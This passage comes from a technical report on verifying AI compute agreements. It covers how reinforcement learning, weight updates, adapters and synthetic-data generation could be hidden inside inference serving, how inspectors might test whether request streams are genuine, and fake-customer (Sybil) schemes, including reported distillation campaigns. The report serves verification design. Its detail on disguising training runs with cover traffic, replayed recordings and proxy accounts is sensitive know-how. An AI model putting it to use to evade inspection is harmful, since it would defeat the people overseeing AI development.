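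*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on contributors' machines spread over the internet. In each round, the machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and a central cluster made eight updates from those answers. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates. In tests reported in *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), generating answers took over 70% of the training time. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 87% for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

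The updates still involve gradient synchronisation, but among far fewer chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes of memory. If each of a reference pod's 256 chips has 80 gigabytes, the pod has 20.5 terabytes. The fit would be tight, but one pod could make all the updates while several others generated answers, and no gradients would cross the links between pods.

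The chips that write answers for training can also serve customers. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight chips and found that serving used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Their system uses the idle time to write answers for training but gives customers priority, and it met its response-time targets. Cloud companies already sell something similar. According to Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*, the company writes training answers for AI labs on the same infrastructure that serves its ordinary customers.

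### Sending out new weights

After an update, the answer-writing machines need the model's new parameters, or weights. In INTELLECT-2, relay servers sent out all 62 gigabytes every round. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second, while the central cluster needed 21 to 22 minutes for its part of the round. Meanwhile, the answer-writing machines kept working with older weights. In earlier tests on a small model, using weights up to four steps old did not harm training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on the next model, also describes training with delayed weights, as well as "in-flight" updates, which replace the weights while machines are still writing.

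Newer systems send much less, because most stored values stay the same from one update to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes this to rounding. The machines that write answers usually store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight tends to be lost in rounding. For a typical weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, but one update moves the weight by only about 0.000003, so it would take about 13 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. In the paper's experiments, about 99% of stored values stayed the same at each update.

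Pretraining does not benefit in the same way. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the learning rate in pretraining, which sets the size of each change, at about 100 times that in reinforcement learning. Gradient traffic doesn't shrink either, because about 99% of gradients are nonzero. However, if several pods share the updating, they can combine this method with DiLoCo. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky cut each exchange from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77 gigabytes, with eight updates between exchanges and similar training results.

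The table compares published sizes. The NeMo-DCR figures come from tests in which 3 to 5% of values changed, more than the 0.6 to 2% that Jiang and colleagues measured in real training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the company Cursor. Fireworks, the cloud company that ran the answer-writing for Composer 2, gives figures for a sample set-up in *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*.

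| Source | Parameters | Full copy | Typical update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion | 62 GB | 62 GB |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 0.11 GB |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 247 GB | 5.8–9.4 GB |
| Fireworks | – | 1,100 GB | 21.8 GB |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | – | "a handful of gigabytes" |

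Fireworks also sends an occasional full copy of the model, but its total traffic over 50 updates was still about 94% lower than if it had sent a full copy every time.

These updates need no direct connection between the machines that train and the machines that write. Cursor uploaded each update to cloud storage, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded it from there. An inspector at one of those sites would see a download from a cloud company, with no sign of a training cluster. Once an update reaches a site, it can spread locally. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which only the first group of chips waited for the transfer between data centres, and the others copied the weights within their own site in under half a second. A tap at the building's edge might therefore record one small download per update, however many pods took part, so the inspector would learn more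 from a meter on each pod.

### A weight update under a 1 Gb/s cap

Lucid Computing's proposed cap lets a pod receive 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second. Its effect on reinforcement learning can be estimated for a trillion-parameter model with updates of the size Fireworks reports. For Kimi K2, Jiang and colleagues cite 12,202 seconds spent generating answers in each step. If that is 87% of the step, the whole step lasts 3.9 hours.

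| What each pod receives | Size | Time at 1 Gb/s | Share of a 3.9-hour step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed update | 21.8 GB | 2.9 minutes | 1.2% |
| Fireworks' full copy | 1.1 TB | 2.4 hours | 63% |
| Full copy at two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 114% |

The cap hardly affects the compressed update. It would not stop even an operator who sent Fireworks' full copy every time, because the pods could keep generating output with the previous weights while the new ones arrived. The largest copy would lengthen each step by about 14%.

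Tighter caps help less here than against pretraining, because the pod that makes the updates has to send only one copy to storage. Under the earlier outbound cap of 3 megabytes a second, sending that copy would take two hours, well within the time each step takes. Scher and Thiergart's allowance, about 2 megabits a second for a reference pod, would stretch each transfer to about a day and make training roughly six times slower. But the operator could send updates less often. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of values changed over eight updates, so one combined update would be only about twice the size of a single one. Sending a combined update every eight steps would make training only about 1.5 times slower, if training still worked with the older weights.

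Weight updates are easier to detect in incoming traffic. A reference pod takes in about 1.8 megabytes of prompts a second, or 25 gigabytes in 3.9 hours, so a 21.8-gigabyte update would nearly double the total. Images and web formatting could make that difference harder to see, but the inspector can also check the weights by having the operator register a hash of every model it serves and explain each replacement. Changing a single value changes the hash, so a model that changed every four hours would stand out even if the updates were tiny. This check requires a tap on the storage network or some other way to confirm which weights the pods load.

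### Collecting the answers

The finished answers have to reach the machines that make the updates. INTELLECT-2's contributors uploaded their answers as files to a remote folder, and other machines checked them before training. Even if all 4,096 answers had run to 10,000 tokens, the longest target length in the main run, they would have filled only 164 megabytes, compared with 62 gigabytes for the weights.

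With mixture-of-experts models, the answer-writing machines may have to return much more data. Training is more stable if the updating machines send each token through the same experts that handled it when the model wrote the answer. Composer 2's answer-writing machines therefore returned a list of the experts used for every token at every expert layer, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method. DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, so the list would have 464 entries per token. At one byte per entry, it would be over 100 times as large as the token's text.

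A reference pod returning such lists at full speed would send about 180 megabytes a second, above Lucid's cap and 60 times the stricter outbound cap. An outbound limit could therefore hinder this kind of training more than one would expect from its small weight updates. But the operator could leave the lists out and accept less stable training, and models without experts don't need them. An inspector who finds these lists in outgoing traffic has strong evidence of training, since customers have little use for them.

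### Requests from programs

In reinforcement learning, programs send most of the requests, and they tend to send the same prompt several times. INTELLECT-2 sent each prompt 16 times and other systems send it eight times, a repetition that an inspector could notice from hashes of the prompts. Traffic can also fall before each model update, as fewer answers remain unfinished. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, three quarters of the answers were complete within the first 30% of the generation time. Operators already have a commercial reason to fill that gap by serving customers or starting the next batch early, and doing so removes the pattern.

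The share of tokens that are input does not help distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary serving. In Gao and colleagues' tests, where models worked on tasks over many turns, prompts and other input made up 77% of tokens for one model and 86% for another. For DeepSeek's ordinary users the share was 78%, or 3.6 tokens sent for each one received.

Training requests can also look realistic when the operator isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cursor trained Composer 2 on coding tasks in simulated work environments, with tools like those its customers use, backed by a copy of its production software, because a model learns more useful skills under realistic conditions. An operator who wanted to hide such a run would already have much of the disguise. Automated requests aren't proof of training either, since Cursor also used them to evaluate its models.

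### Writing data for another model

A finished model can generate training examples for a different model. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, had earlier released SYNTHETIC-1, a dataset of two million worked solutions that contributors made with DeepSeek-R1. The machines generating such data need no new weights because their model never changes. Hash checks would find nothing wrong, and rerunning the requests would only confirm that the declared model produced the answers.

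At full rate, the reference site generates 154 million tokens a second, enough to produce a ten-trillion-token training set in 18 hours. That text, about 40 terabytes, could leave the building as ordinary answers, and the second model might then train on it at another site or years later. The only trace at the first site would be the large volume of text sent to one recipient, and a large customer could have a legitimate reason for that.

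### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's existing weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns, it trains two narrow tables whose product has the same shape and adds that product to the original. The number of trained values falls from *m* × *n* to

*r* × (*m* + *n*),

where *r*, the rank, is a small number that the operator chooses. With 8,192 rows and columns and a rank of 16, it falls from 67 million to 262,000, or 0.39%.

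If the same share applied throughout the earlier 100-billion-parameter model, the adapter would have about 390 million values and occupy 0.8 gigabytes. Synchronising its gradients between pods would mean sending 1.6 gigabytes per step instead of 400, which would take 12.5 seconds instead of 53 minutes under a 1 Gb/s cap. The pods could synchronise after every ten-second step, without needing DiLoCo, and lose only a fifth of their speed, provided the exchange ran while they computed.

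Moving a finished adapter would attract little attention, because honest services load adapters too. Lucid Computing says many uses of LoRA in serving would fit fairly easily within its capped pods. The main limit on adapters is that they adjust an existing model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* leaves open whether similar methods could train a strong model from scratch.

### What an agreement should count as training

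An agreement could count all this work as training. The case is strongest for reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own coding test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. Part of that gain came from further pretraining. INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on its starting model, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

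If the agreement sets a computing limit, it should include the computing used to generate answers for training. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a limit that covered only model updates would allow runs 5.5 times as large as it appeared to. Counting whole machines would be unfair where the same chips also serve customers, so operators would have to report how many tokens they generated for training, a number that traffic volume alone can't confirm.

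The second choice is to limit work by its declared purpose. An answer for a customer and an answer for training can be identical, so an agreement might regulate how the operator uses the answers. Serving pods would run only registered weights, while pods declared for reinforcement learning or data generation would have their own computing allowances. This leaves room for evaluations and other honest automated work. The weakness is that an operator can store answers written for customers and train on them later.

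Negotiators could also accept that inspectors cannot tell this work from serving by its traffic, and use network checks only against large pretraining runs. Lucid takes roughly this position, leaving reinforcement learning and fine-tuning within a single pod to a later system based on recomputation. A limit on pretraining would still restrict the models that operators can start from, and inspectors would make fewer accusations they couldn't prove. But the exemption could become very large if, as Jaghouar and colleagues expect, writing answers takes a growing share of training compute.

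The three kinds of work need different rules. Reinforcement learning, including the answer-writing, should count as training because the weights on the answer-writing machines have to keep changing and an inspector can check for that. Data generation doesn't change the weights, so an agreement can limit it only through declared purposes and checks on who receives the text. Adapters fall in between, because an inspector can require operators to register them but can't use the register to find one that an operator trains inside a single pod and never declares.

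## Testing whether a request stream looks genuine

When an operator secretly switches pods from serving to training, those pods stop generating answers. If 120 of the reference site's 400 pods switch, the site generates about 46 million fewer tokens a second, and traffic at the building's edge drops. The operator could fill the gap with invented requests and answers. To detect this, an inspector would first compare the request stream with traffic that cloud companies have measured.

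*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed requests to Alibaba's cloud service. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records from a marketplace where customers around the world choose among many models. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) released a full year of records from a hosting platform, apparently Chutes, where two of the researchers work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform for AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and use tools to carry out a task.

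| Study | Source | Period | Requests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Alibaba Cloud | Four months | 3.54 billion | 12 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Global marketplace | Four months | 1.48 billion | Over 50 |
| Nixon and colleagues | Hosting platform | April 2025 to April 2026 | 6.12 billion | 9,174 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Agent platform with over 10,000 chips | Two weeks | 11.7 million (a sample) | Several |

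All four studies rely on logs from the serving software, which record the time of each request and the number of tokens in its prompt and answer. An inspector would need similar logs, or readable traffic at the edge, to make the same measurements.

### Bursts and steady streams

The usual measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If six requests arrive exactly four seconds apart, the coefficient is 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 seconds, the mean is still four seconds but the standard deviation is six, so the coefficient is 1.5. Requests that arrive at random and independently of each other have a coefficient of 1, and higher values indicate bursts.

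Xiang and colleagues found values above 1 for most of Alibaba's general-purpose models, probably because programs submit requests in batches. Nixon and colleagues found the same for most models on their platform, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. However, *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) cites a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which the degree of burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next.

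Some honest traffic has no bursts, so their absence does not prove that a request stream is fake. Requests to an Alibaba role-playing model stayed non-bursty for the whole day that Xiang's team examined, perhaps because people were typing them into chatbots. Two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had coefficients close to or below 1. Alibaba's largest general model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady on Thursday and Friday.

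A sudden change in a request stream does not show that it is fake. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examined records from two commercial providers and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The set of models in use changed between 54 and 766 times an hour, and request patterns sometimes shifted within minutes for no visible reason.

Inspectors also have to agree on what to measure. Zhang and colleagues calculated the coefficient from the number of requests per second instead of the gaps between requests. By that measure, random arrivals don't give a value of 1, so an inspector can't compare their figures directly with Alibaba's.

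### Clusters within a millisecond

Software that imitates bursts often draws the gaps between requests from a gamma distribution, whose two parameters set the mean gap and the coefficient of variation. Very different streams can share those two values. Suppose a program sends ten requests within one millisecond, once every second. Nine gaps in ten are practically zero and the tenth lasts about a second, so the mean is 0.1 seconds and the coefficient is 3. A gamma distribution with the same mean and coefficient makes only about half of the gaps shorter than a millisecond. One in ten of the program's requests starts a run of ten within a millisecond, compared with about one in 900 in the gamma imitation.

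Zhang's team found such clusters only for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Requests to those models averaged 2.63 per millisecond, with a variance of 2.97. These figures must exclude empty milliseconds, because the average would otherwise imply 27 billion requests in four months, and the whole dataset has only 1.48 billion. If all of those had arrived at random, milliseconds with any requests would have averaged about 1.07, so the clustering is strong.

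This test would catch a crude imitation, but the same paper describes a generator that could pass it by adding a second distribution for the number of requests in each millisecond. The test would also be of little use for a site that serves only large models, because larger models received too few requests for clustering at that scale to matter.

### Daily cycles and message lengths

Demand at Alibaba peaked in the afternoon and fell steeply in the early morning. On Nixon's platform, it was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (Universal Time). Zhang's marketplace had no pronounced daily cycle in requests because its customers live all over the world. An inspector who treated flat demand as suspicious would therefore wrongly suspect a global service of cheating.

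Prompt lengths usually have a long tail, with a few very long prompts among many short ones. For most of the Alibaba models, answer lengths followed an exponential distribution, so an answer already 500 tokens long has the same expected remaining length as one that has just begun. For reasoning models, by contrast, the working was on average up to four times as long as the final answer, and the ratio between the two clustered around two values.

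These statistics change during the day and over the year, and they differ between companies. Average prompt length at Alibaba varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day and answer length by up to 1.46, and the two moved independently. For one model, prompts grew by 13% between midnight and the afternoon while answers shrank by 18%. On Nixon's platform, the median answer fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 in a year. Over that year, customers there sent about 14 tokens for each one they received, compared with 3.6 for DeepSeek's users. Comparing a site's traffic with a profile from another company, or from last year, could therefore make genuine traffic look unusual.

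### Conversations and repeated context

A chat service normally receives the whole conversation again with every new message. If the first prompt has 1,200 tokens and the answer has 300, the next prompt should have more than 1,500. Nixon's team didn't have the text of the requests, so they used this rule to group each user's requests to the same model into conversations. An inspector could use it to catch a forger who picks each prompt length independently, but legitimate software that shortens or summarises old messages also breaks the rule.

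The serving software can reuse its earlier work on the repeated part of a prompt. On Nixon's platform, most requests reused either nearly all of their context or almost none of it, as expected from a mix of continuing and new conversations. About half of the repeat requests from one user to one model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and around 80% within ten seconds. Programs must have sent many of these requests, because no person can type one in 0.1 seconds.

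By contrast, Xiang's team could link only about 10% of the requests in Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 service to multi-turn conversations, though their method missed some. Those conversations averaged 3.5 turns, typically with about 100 seconds between messages.

### Few customers and many programs

A few customers can send a large share of a genuine service's requests, though an inspector might expect many customers of similar size. For one Alibaba model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests, and for DeepSeek-R1, ten of 25,913 sent half. (A customer here can be a company whose own app has many users.) These large customers also explain much of the variation in total traffic. Each behaved fairly consistently apart from its request rate, and the overall pattern changed as different ones became busier.

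Honest customers' traffic can even look like coordinated fraud. Nixon's team found a popular model whose traffic jumped mid-month, when many accounts became active in the same period. They suggest that related accounts may have been sharing the load to stay under the platform's limits. Whether such accounts belong to real outside users is a separate question from whether their traffic looks normal.

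Agents make the traffic look even less like human activity. On Zheng's platform, agents started 35.8% of tasks without a user's prompting. These tasks were spread fairly evenly over the day, while user-started tasks followed working hours. Much of the automatic work recurred, and 88.3% of the recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically ran at least once every half hour.

Agent requests have very long prompts and short answers. The median prompt on Zheng's platform was 70,026 tokens and the median answer 188, and the typical request reused 98.1% of its input. *TraceLab* (2026) reports similar medians for coding agents, with about 119,000 tokens of reused context, 875 new input tokens and 214 tokens of output. Agents also pause for long periods. In a day's traffic from three deployed agent applications, sessions spent far more time idle than working (*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*,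 2026).

Agents change the traffic an inspector should expect at the building's edge. If an agent runs elsewhere and resends its whole context, a request with Zheng's median lengths brings in about 280 kilobytes of text and sends out about 47 kilobytes of wrapped answer. In the reference site's estimate, incoming text is only a fiftieth of outgoing traffic. A site could shift from the second pattern to the first because its customers had started using agents.

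### Generated and recorded streams

Engineers need realistic traffic to test new serving systems, so they have built generators that reproduce these statistics. ServeGen, the software released with Xiang's study, simulates each customer separately, with its own request rate, burstiness and message lengths, then merges the customers into one stream. Xiang's team compared it with the common method of resampling the total traffic. They divided the traffic into three-second windows and plotted average message length against request rate. The common method produced too few extreme rates and barely captured the link between rate and length, while ServeGen came much closer to the real traffic.

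The generator released with FineServe can replay real records or draw new requests from fitted distributions. In a test with 1,000 requests for each of several model groups, the two methods produced similar burst patterns. Other generators imitate agents. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), each simulated task has a planner, four workers and a program that combines their results. The workers share a long opening text and wait for tools whose delays come from published measurements.

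Such generators can still get details wrong. The four workers in that design can run side by side, but on Zheng's platform only 0.225% of the request pairs that branched from the same point overlapped in time. An inspector might notice a stream full of parallel workers, though other agent platforms may well run workers in parallel. None of these generators was tested against someone trying to tell its output from real traffic. The published comparisons are mostly graphs, so they don't show how hard it would be for a determined inspector to detect a generated stream.

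Even so, a good statistical match is weak evidence that a stream is genuine. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a stream is forged, and uses a test that passes 95% of genuine streams and 90% of forged ones. If the stream passes, the chance of forgery falls only to 9.5%. If it fails, the chance rises to 18%, which is probably too low to justify an accusation.

Replaying recorded traffic avoids many of the generators' errors because the recording contains real bursts, conversations and lengths. Nixon's records are free to download and include times, token counts and anonymous user labels, but not the text of prompts or answers. The entire platform produced an average of only about 80,000 tokens a second, roughly a fifth of what one reference pod can produce, so replacing the reference site's 46 million tokens a second would take about 580 copies of the recording running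 at once.

Scaling up a recorded request stream can distort its timing. Xiang's team scaled up the multi-turn requests from the DeepSeek-R1 service in two ways. Compressing the gaps between all requests made the stream very bursty. Starting conversations more often, while keeping the original pauses within each one, made the stream steadier than the original.

An operator that has run a large service would have its own recordings of real traffic to replay, at the right scale. The inspector can check for this by keeping old records and looking for repeats. If two unrelated requests have the same length one time in 100, the chance that ten in a row match is one in 10²⁰. Scheduled jobs can legitimately repeat the same sequence of lengths, so a match is a reason to ask about the customer rather than proof of replay. The operator could also alter a recording enough to avoid an exact match, and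 the inspector would then have to rely on statistics again.

### Does imitation always fail?

The best-known argument that imitation cannot work comes from research on internet censorship. Some programs try to get Tor traffic past censors by making it look like Skype calls or ordinary web browsing. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov (2013) tested several of these programs in *The Parrot is Dead* and concluded that imitation is fundamentally flawed, because a censor needs to find only a few discrepancies to detect it.

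SkypeMorph and StegoTorus, two of the programs that imitated Skype, passed the tests of packet sizes and timing but failed on other details. A real Skype call had a separate control connection beside the main one, and neither program produced it. Adding a fake control connection with no link to the call would not have solved the problem. When the researchers dropped a few packets from a real call, activity on the control connection jumped, and closing that connection ended the call. A fake connection would show neither effect.

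Much of this argument does not apply to a data centre, because the operator can run the real model on the real serving software, with all the usual errors and quirks. Houmansadr's team also recommended using the real protocol instead of imitating it. Kadianakis (2013) drew the same conclusion in *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a post on a Tor mailing list, and suggested using an actual web browser and web server.

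| What an imitator has to reproduce | Example from the 2013 study | How hard this is for a data centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of particular software | Bugs that identify one version of a web server | Easy, because the operator runs the real software |
| Replies to an outsider's probes | A real Skype relay node passes on a stranger's call | Easy, if some pods still serve |
| Links between parts of the traffic | Closing the control connection ends the call | Harder, because prompts depend on earlier answers and delays depend on load |
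| Behaviour of users | Nobody makes hundreds of Skype calls at once | Harder, but honest customers vary enormously |
| Variety over time | Real calls never repeat the same sizes and timings | Hard with recordings, easier with a generator |

Probing is weaker here than it was against the Skype imitators. An inspector can pose as a customer and confirm that the site answers, but a site with 280 pods that really serve customers will pass that test. The reply doesn't show whether the requests that supposedly keep the other 120 busy are genuine.

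The links between parts of the traffic offer better tests. When a pod handles more requests at once, each answer slows down. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, the time for one round of new tokens is

*α* + *X* × *δ*,

where *X* is the number of active requests, *α* a fixed time and *δ* the time that each request adds. If *α* is 10 milliseconds and *δ* is 0.1, a pod needs 15 milliseconds per round with 50 requests and 25 with 150. With values fitted to two small models on an H100, the formula predicted the average time between tokens to within about 5 and 8% at light to moderate loads. Invented answers released on a timer would not slow down in this way unless the operator built that in. If real answers were slower than the formula predicted, the chips might be doing other work too.

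With the operator's consent, an inspector could also use an active tap to delay some answers by five seconds. A person or an agent that needs the answer before continuing will send the next request later, whereas a recording played back at its original times will not. In chat traffic, if the gaps between messages have a standard deviation of 100 seconds, the inspector would need about 7,000 delayed conversations and as many undelayed ones to detect the shift reliably. Agent traffic would require far fewer, because the gaps are usually shorter.

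These tests detect recordings and simple generators, but not an operator that runs live client programs, because those programs really do wait for their answers. The 2013 argument therefore holds for simple forgeries, but gives much less reason to expect that an inspector could recognise a careful one.

### What encrypted streams reveal

An observer can also infer from encrypted packets which model is answering and what kind of request it received. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, a classifier that used only packet sizes, times and directions identified which of ten models had produced a stream, with 97.7% accuracy. It could distinguish two models built on the same base. Using only the packets that carried the answers, it sorted prompts that were not in its training data into six categories, such as coding or summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared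 with 17% for guessing.

The way each answer broke up into bursts was the best indicator of which model produced it. Total answer volume identified the model only 23% of the time. An operator that sent the right number of bytes in the wrong pattern could therefore fail a check against its declared model. But the burst pattern comes from the serving system as a whole, and an operator who has that system could copy it. The experiment also used small models (roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters) on the researchers' own server, and rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

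Honest services sometimes hide these patterns to protect their users, so an unclear fingerprint is not a sign of cheating. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI pads the packets of its web chatbot and that many services put several tokens in each packet. Only one of the seven kinds of deployment it examined was fully protected. On medical and legal applications, the paper's attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation from encrypted traffic. An inspector's log of packet sizes and times therefore needs almost as much protection as the conversations themselves.

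### The price of cover traffic in bandwidth

Filling the gap left by the 120 pods takes little network capacity. At 250 bytes per token, 46 million invented tokens a second come to 11.5 gigabytes, or about 92 gigabits, a second. The 280 pods that still serve send 216 gigabits a second, so the invented tokens add 43%. The real and invented answers add up to the 308 gigabits a second that the site sent before, which still fits on one 400-gigabit link. The matching prompts would add less than 2 gigabits a second in the other direction, or considerably more if the invented customers were agents.

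The two transceivers for such a link cost $900, while 120 pods cost about $1.4 billion. An operator that sent the traffic to distant machines would also pay to carry about 22 petabytes during a run as long as Beam's. Removing the wrapping around each token, as suggested earlier for bandwidth caps, would make the disguise even cheaper by cutting the traffic to about 1.5 gigabits a second.

Generating the answers takes most of the compute. If the declared model produced 46 million tokens a second, it would occupy the same 120 pods that the operator wanted for training. Cover traffic saves chips only if the answers are recordings, filler or output from a smaller model.

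## Confirming that requests come from outside users

Cover answers of any kind must appear to respond to someone's requests. The operator can send those requests itself, and if its client programs behave like real users' programs, arrival statistics won't reveal that the requests are its own. The inspector could instead check whether the people and companies behind the requests exist and are independent of the operator.

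The edge of the data centre is a poor place to confirm that requests come from outside users, because requests usually arrive there over the operator's own network, from a gateway that has already removed the users' encryption. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* treats those internal links as part of the outside world because they lie beyond its tap. A user's request and one generated by a program at the operator's head office could therefore reach the tap from the same address. The wording of a request is little help, since users can write anything. The operator has account records with names and payment details, but it can fake these as well as the requests.

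### One party posing as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its usual name. It discusses peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Keeping copies on several computers protects a file only if the computers have different owners, but one owner can pose as many owners.

A checker has three ways to find out whether two identities belong to different parties. It can rely on a trusted authority to certify this, test the identities directly, or let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur proved that direct testing and vouching fail under realistic conditions.

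A direct test requires the customers to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computing puzzles at once. But a party with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as *ρ* participants. If an inspector accepted any customer that could show the computing power of one office computer, an operator with 10,000 times that power could pose as 10,000 customers. The customers also have to be tested at the same time. Otherwise the operator could use the same machines, or the same few hundred employees, to pose as one set of customers on Monday and another on Tuesday.

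Vouching fails once the inspector has accepted a few false identities. Suppose the inspector accepts any company that three already accepted companies vouch for as a real business. An operator that gets three shell companies accepted can then add as many more as it likes.

That leaves the trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. It also points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Those that recognise computers by internet address depend on whoever hands out the addresses, and those that use keys built into hardware depend on whoever issues the keys.

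### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The American company Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on false customers. It does not sell access to its model Claude in China, and it accuses several Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It says they train their own models on these answers, a practice called distillation. The February figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the June figures from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and the September figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

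| Accused company | Published | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | February | – | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | June | April–June | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba | September | May–July | Over 3,500 on the busiest day | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May–July | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million |
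| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic traced the earlier campaigns through internet addresses, technical details of the requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Variations of one prompt could also arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. But one reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

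These figures cover only what Anthropic found, and the two Alibaba counts are hard to reconcile. According to the September report, the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even if every day in July had matched that peak, about 58 million exchanges would remain for May and June, twice the earlier total for April to June. The first count either left out much of the campaign or stopped well before the end of June.

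An inspector would have a harder job than Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to find the false accounts and had the payment records, whereas an inspector would be relying on records held by the company under suspicion. Cover requests would also be harder to spot because they can be about anything, while distillation requires prompts about particular skills, such as coding.

On the other hand, a cheating operator would need far more traffic than the Alibaba campaign generated. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, that campaign drew about 69,000 tokens a second at its peak. Replacing the output of 120 of the reference site's pods takes 46 million tokens a second, about 670 times as much. The operator would need 2.3 million accounts as busy as those in the Alibaba campaign. A few invented companies with very heavy use would be much easier to manage, so the inspector should start with the largest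 customers.

### Test requests through ordinary accounts

An inspector who sends test requests while posing as a customer learns little from the replies alone, and the site may not have produced them. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. An operator could similarly have its customers' requests answered elsewhere while its own chips trained a model. The inspector therefore has to find the test requests in the records from the site's taps.

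Taps on individual pods make this test much stronger. If a router spreads 4,000 test requests at random over the reference site's 400 pods, each pod gets ten on average, and the chance that at least one pod gets none is about 2%. If 120 pods handled only invented requests, none of them would receive a test request. The operator could let those pods answer a few real customers, but they would still receive too few test requests for their declared load.

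Honest operators often don't route requests at random. They may keep a conversation on the pod that holds its cached context, or reserve pods for one large customer. A pod that receives no test requests is therefore a reason to ask who uses it, but it doesn't prove cheating.

The inspector learns nothing about real customers from this check. A state-backed operator would try to recognise the inspector's accounts by their payments, addresses or habits and treat their requests differently. The inspector could make that harder by asking established customers to send some of the requests.

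### Logs from network carriers

The carriers that connect users to the provider's gateway could supply their own records of the traffic's sizes, times and addresses, which would show whether data left the operator's network. If the operator generated the cover traffic internally, the reference site's taps would record 308 gigabits a second of answers while the carriers delivered only about 216. The comparison would need calibration, since a gateway may compress answers or remove some of the wrapping.

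Carrier logs reveal who uses a service and when, so the inspector should ask for totals by network or region where those are enough. An operator could defeat the check by sending the invented traffic out to machines elsewhere, which would cost little compared with the value of the pods. An address doesn't show who controls a machine. According to Anthropic, the accounts it linked to Alibaba used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from private homes. A state could also order its carriers to alter their logs. Carriers in third countries are more independent, but they see only the customers whose traffic they carry.

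### Signed receipts and proof of personhood

A customer's phone or computer could sign a receipt for each answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. If the receipt contained a hash of the answer's text, the inspector could match it to the text recorded at the site. This would prove that a device with a valid key had received the answer. But a permanent key would let the inspector follow one customer's use over time. Changing the key regularly would protect privacy but make it easier for one device to pose as many.

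A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential. A well-designed credential does not reveal the holder's name, so the inspector could count users without learning who they were.

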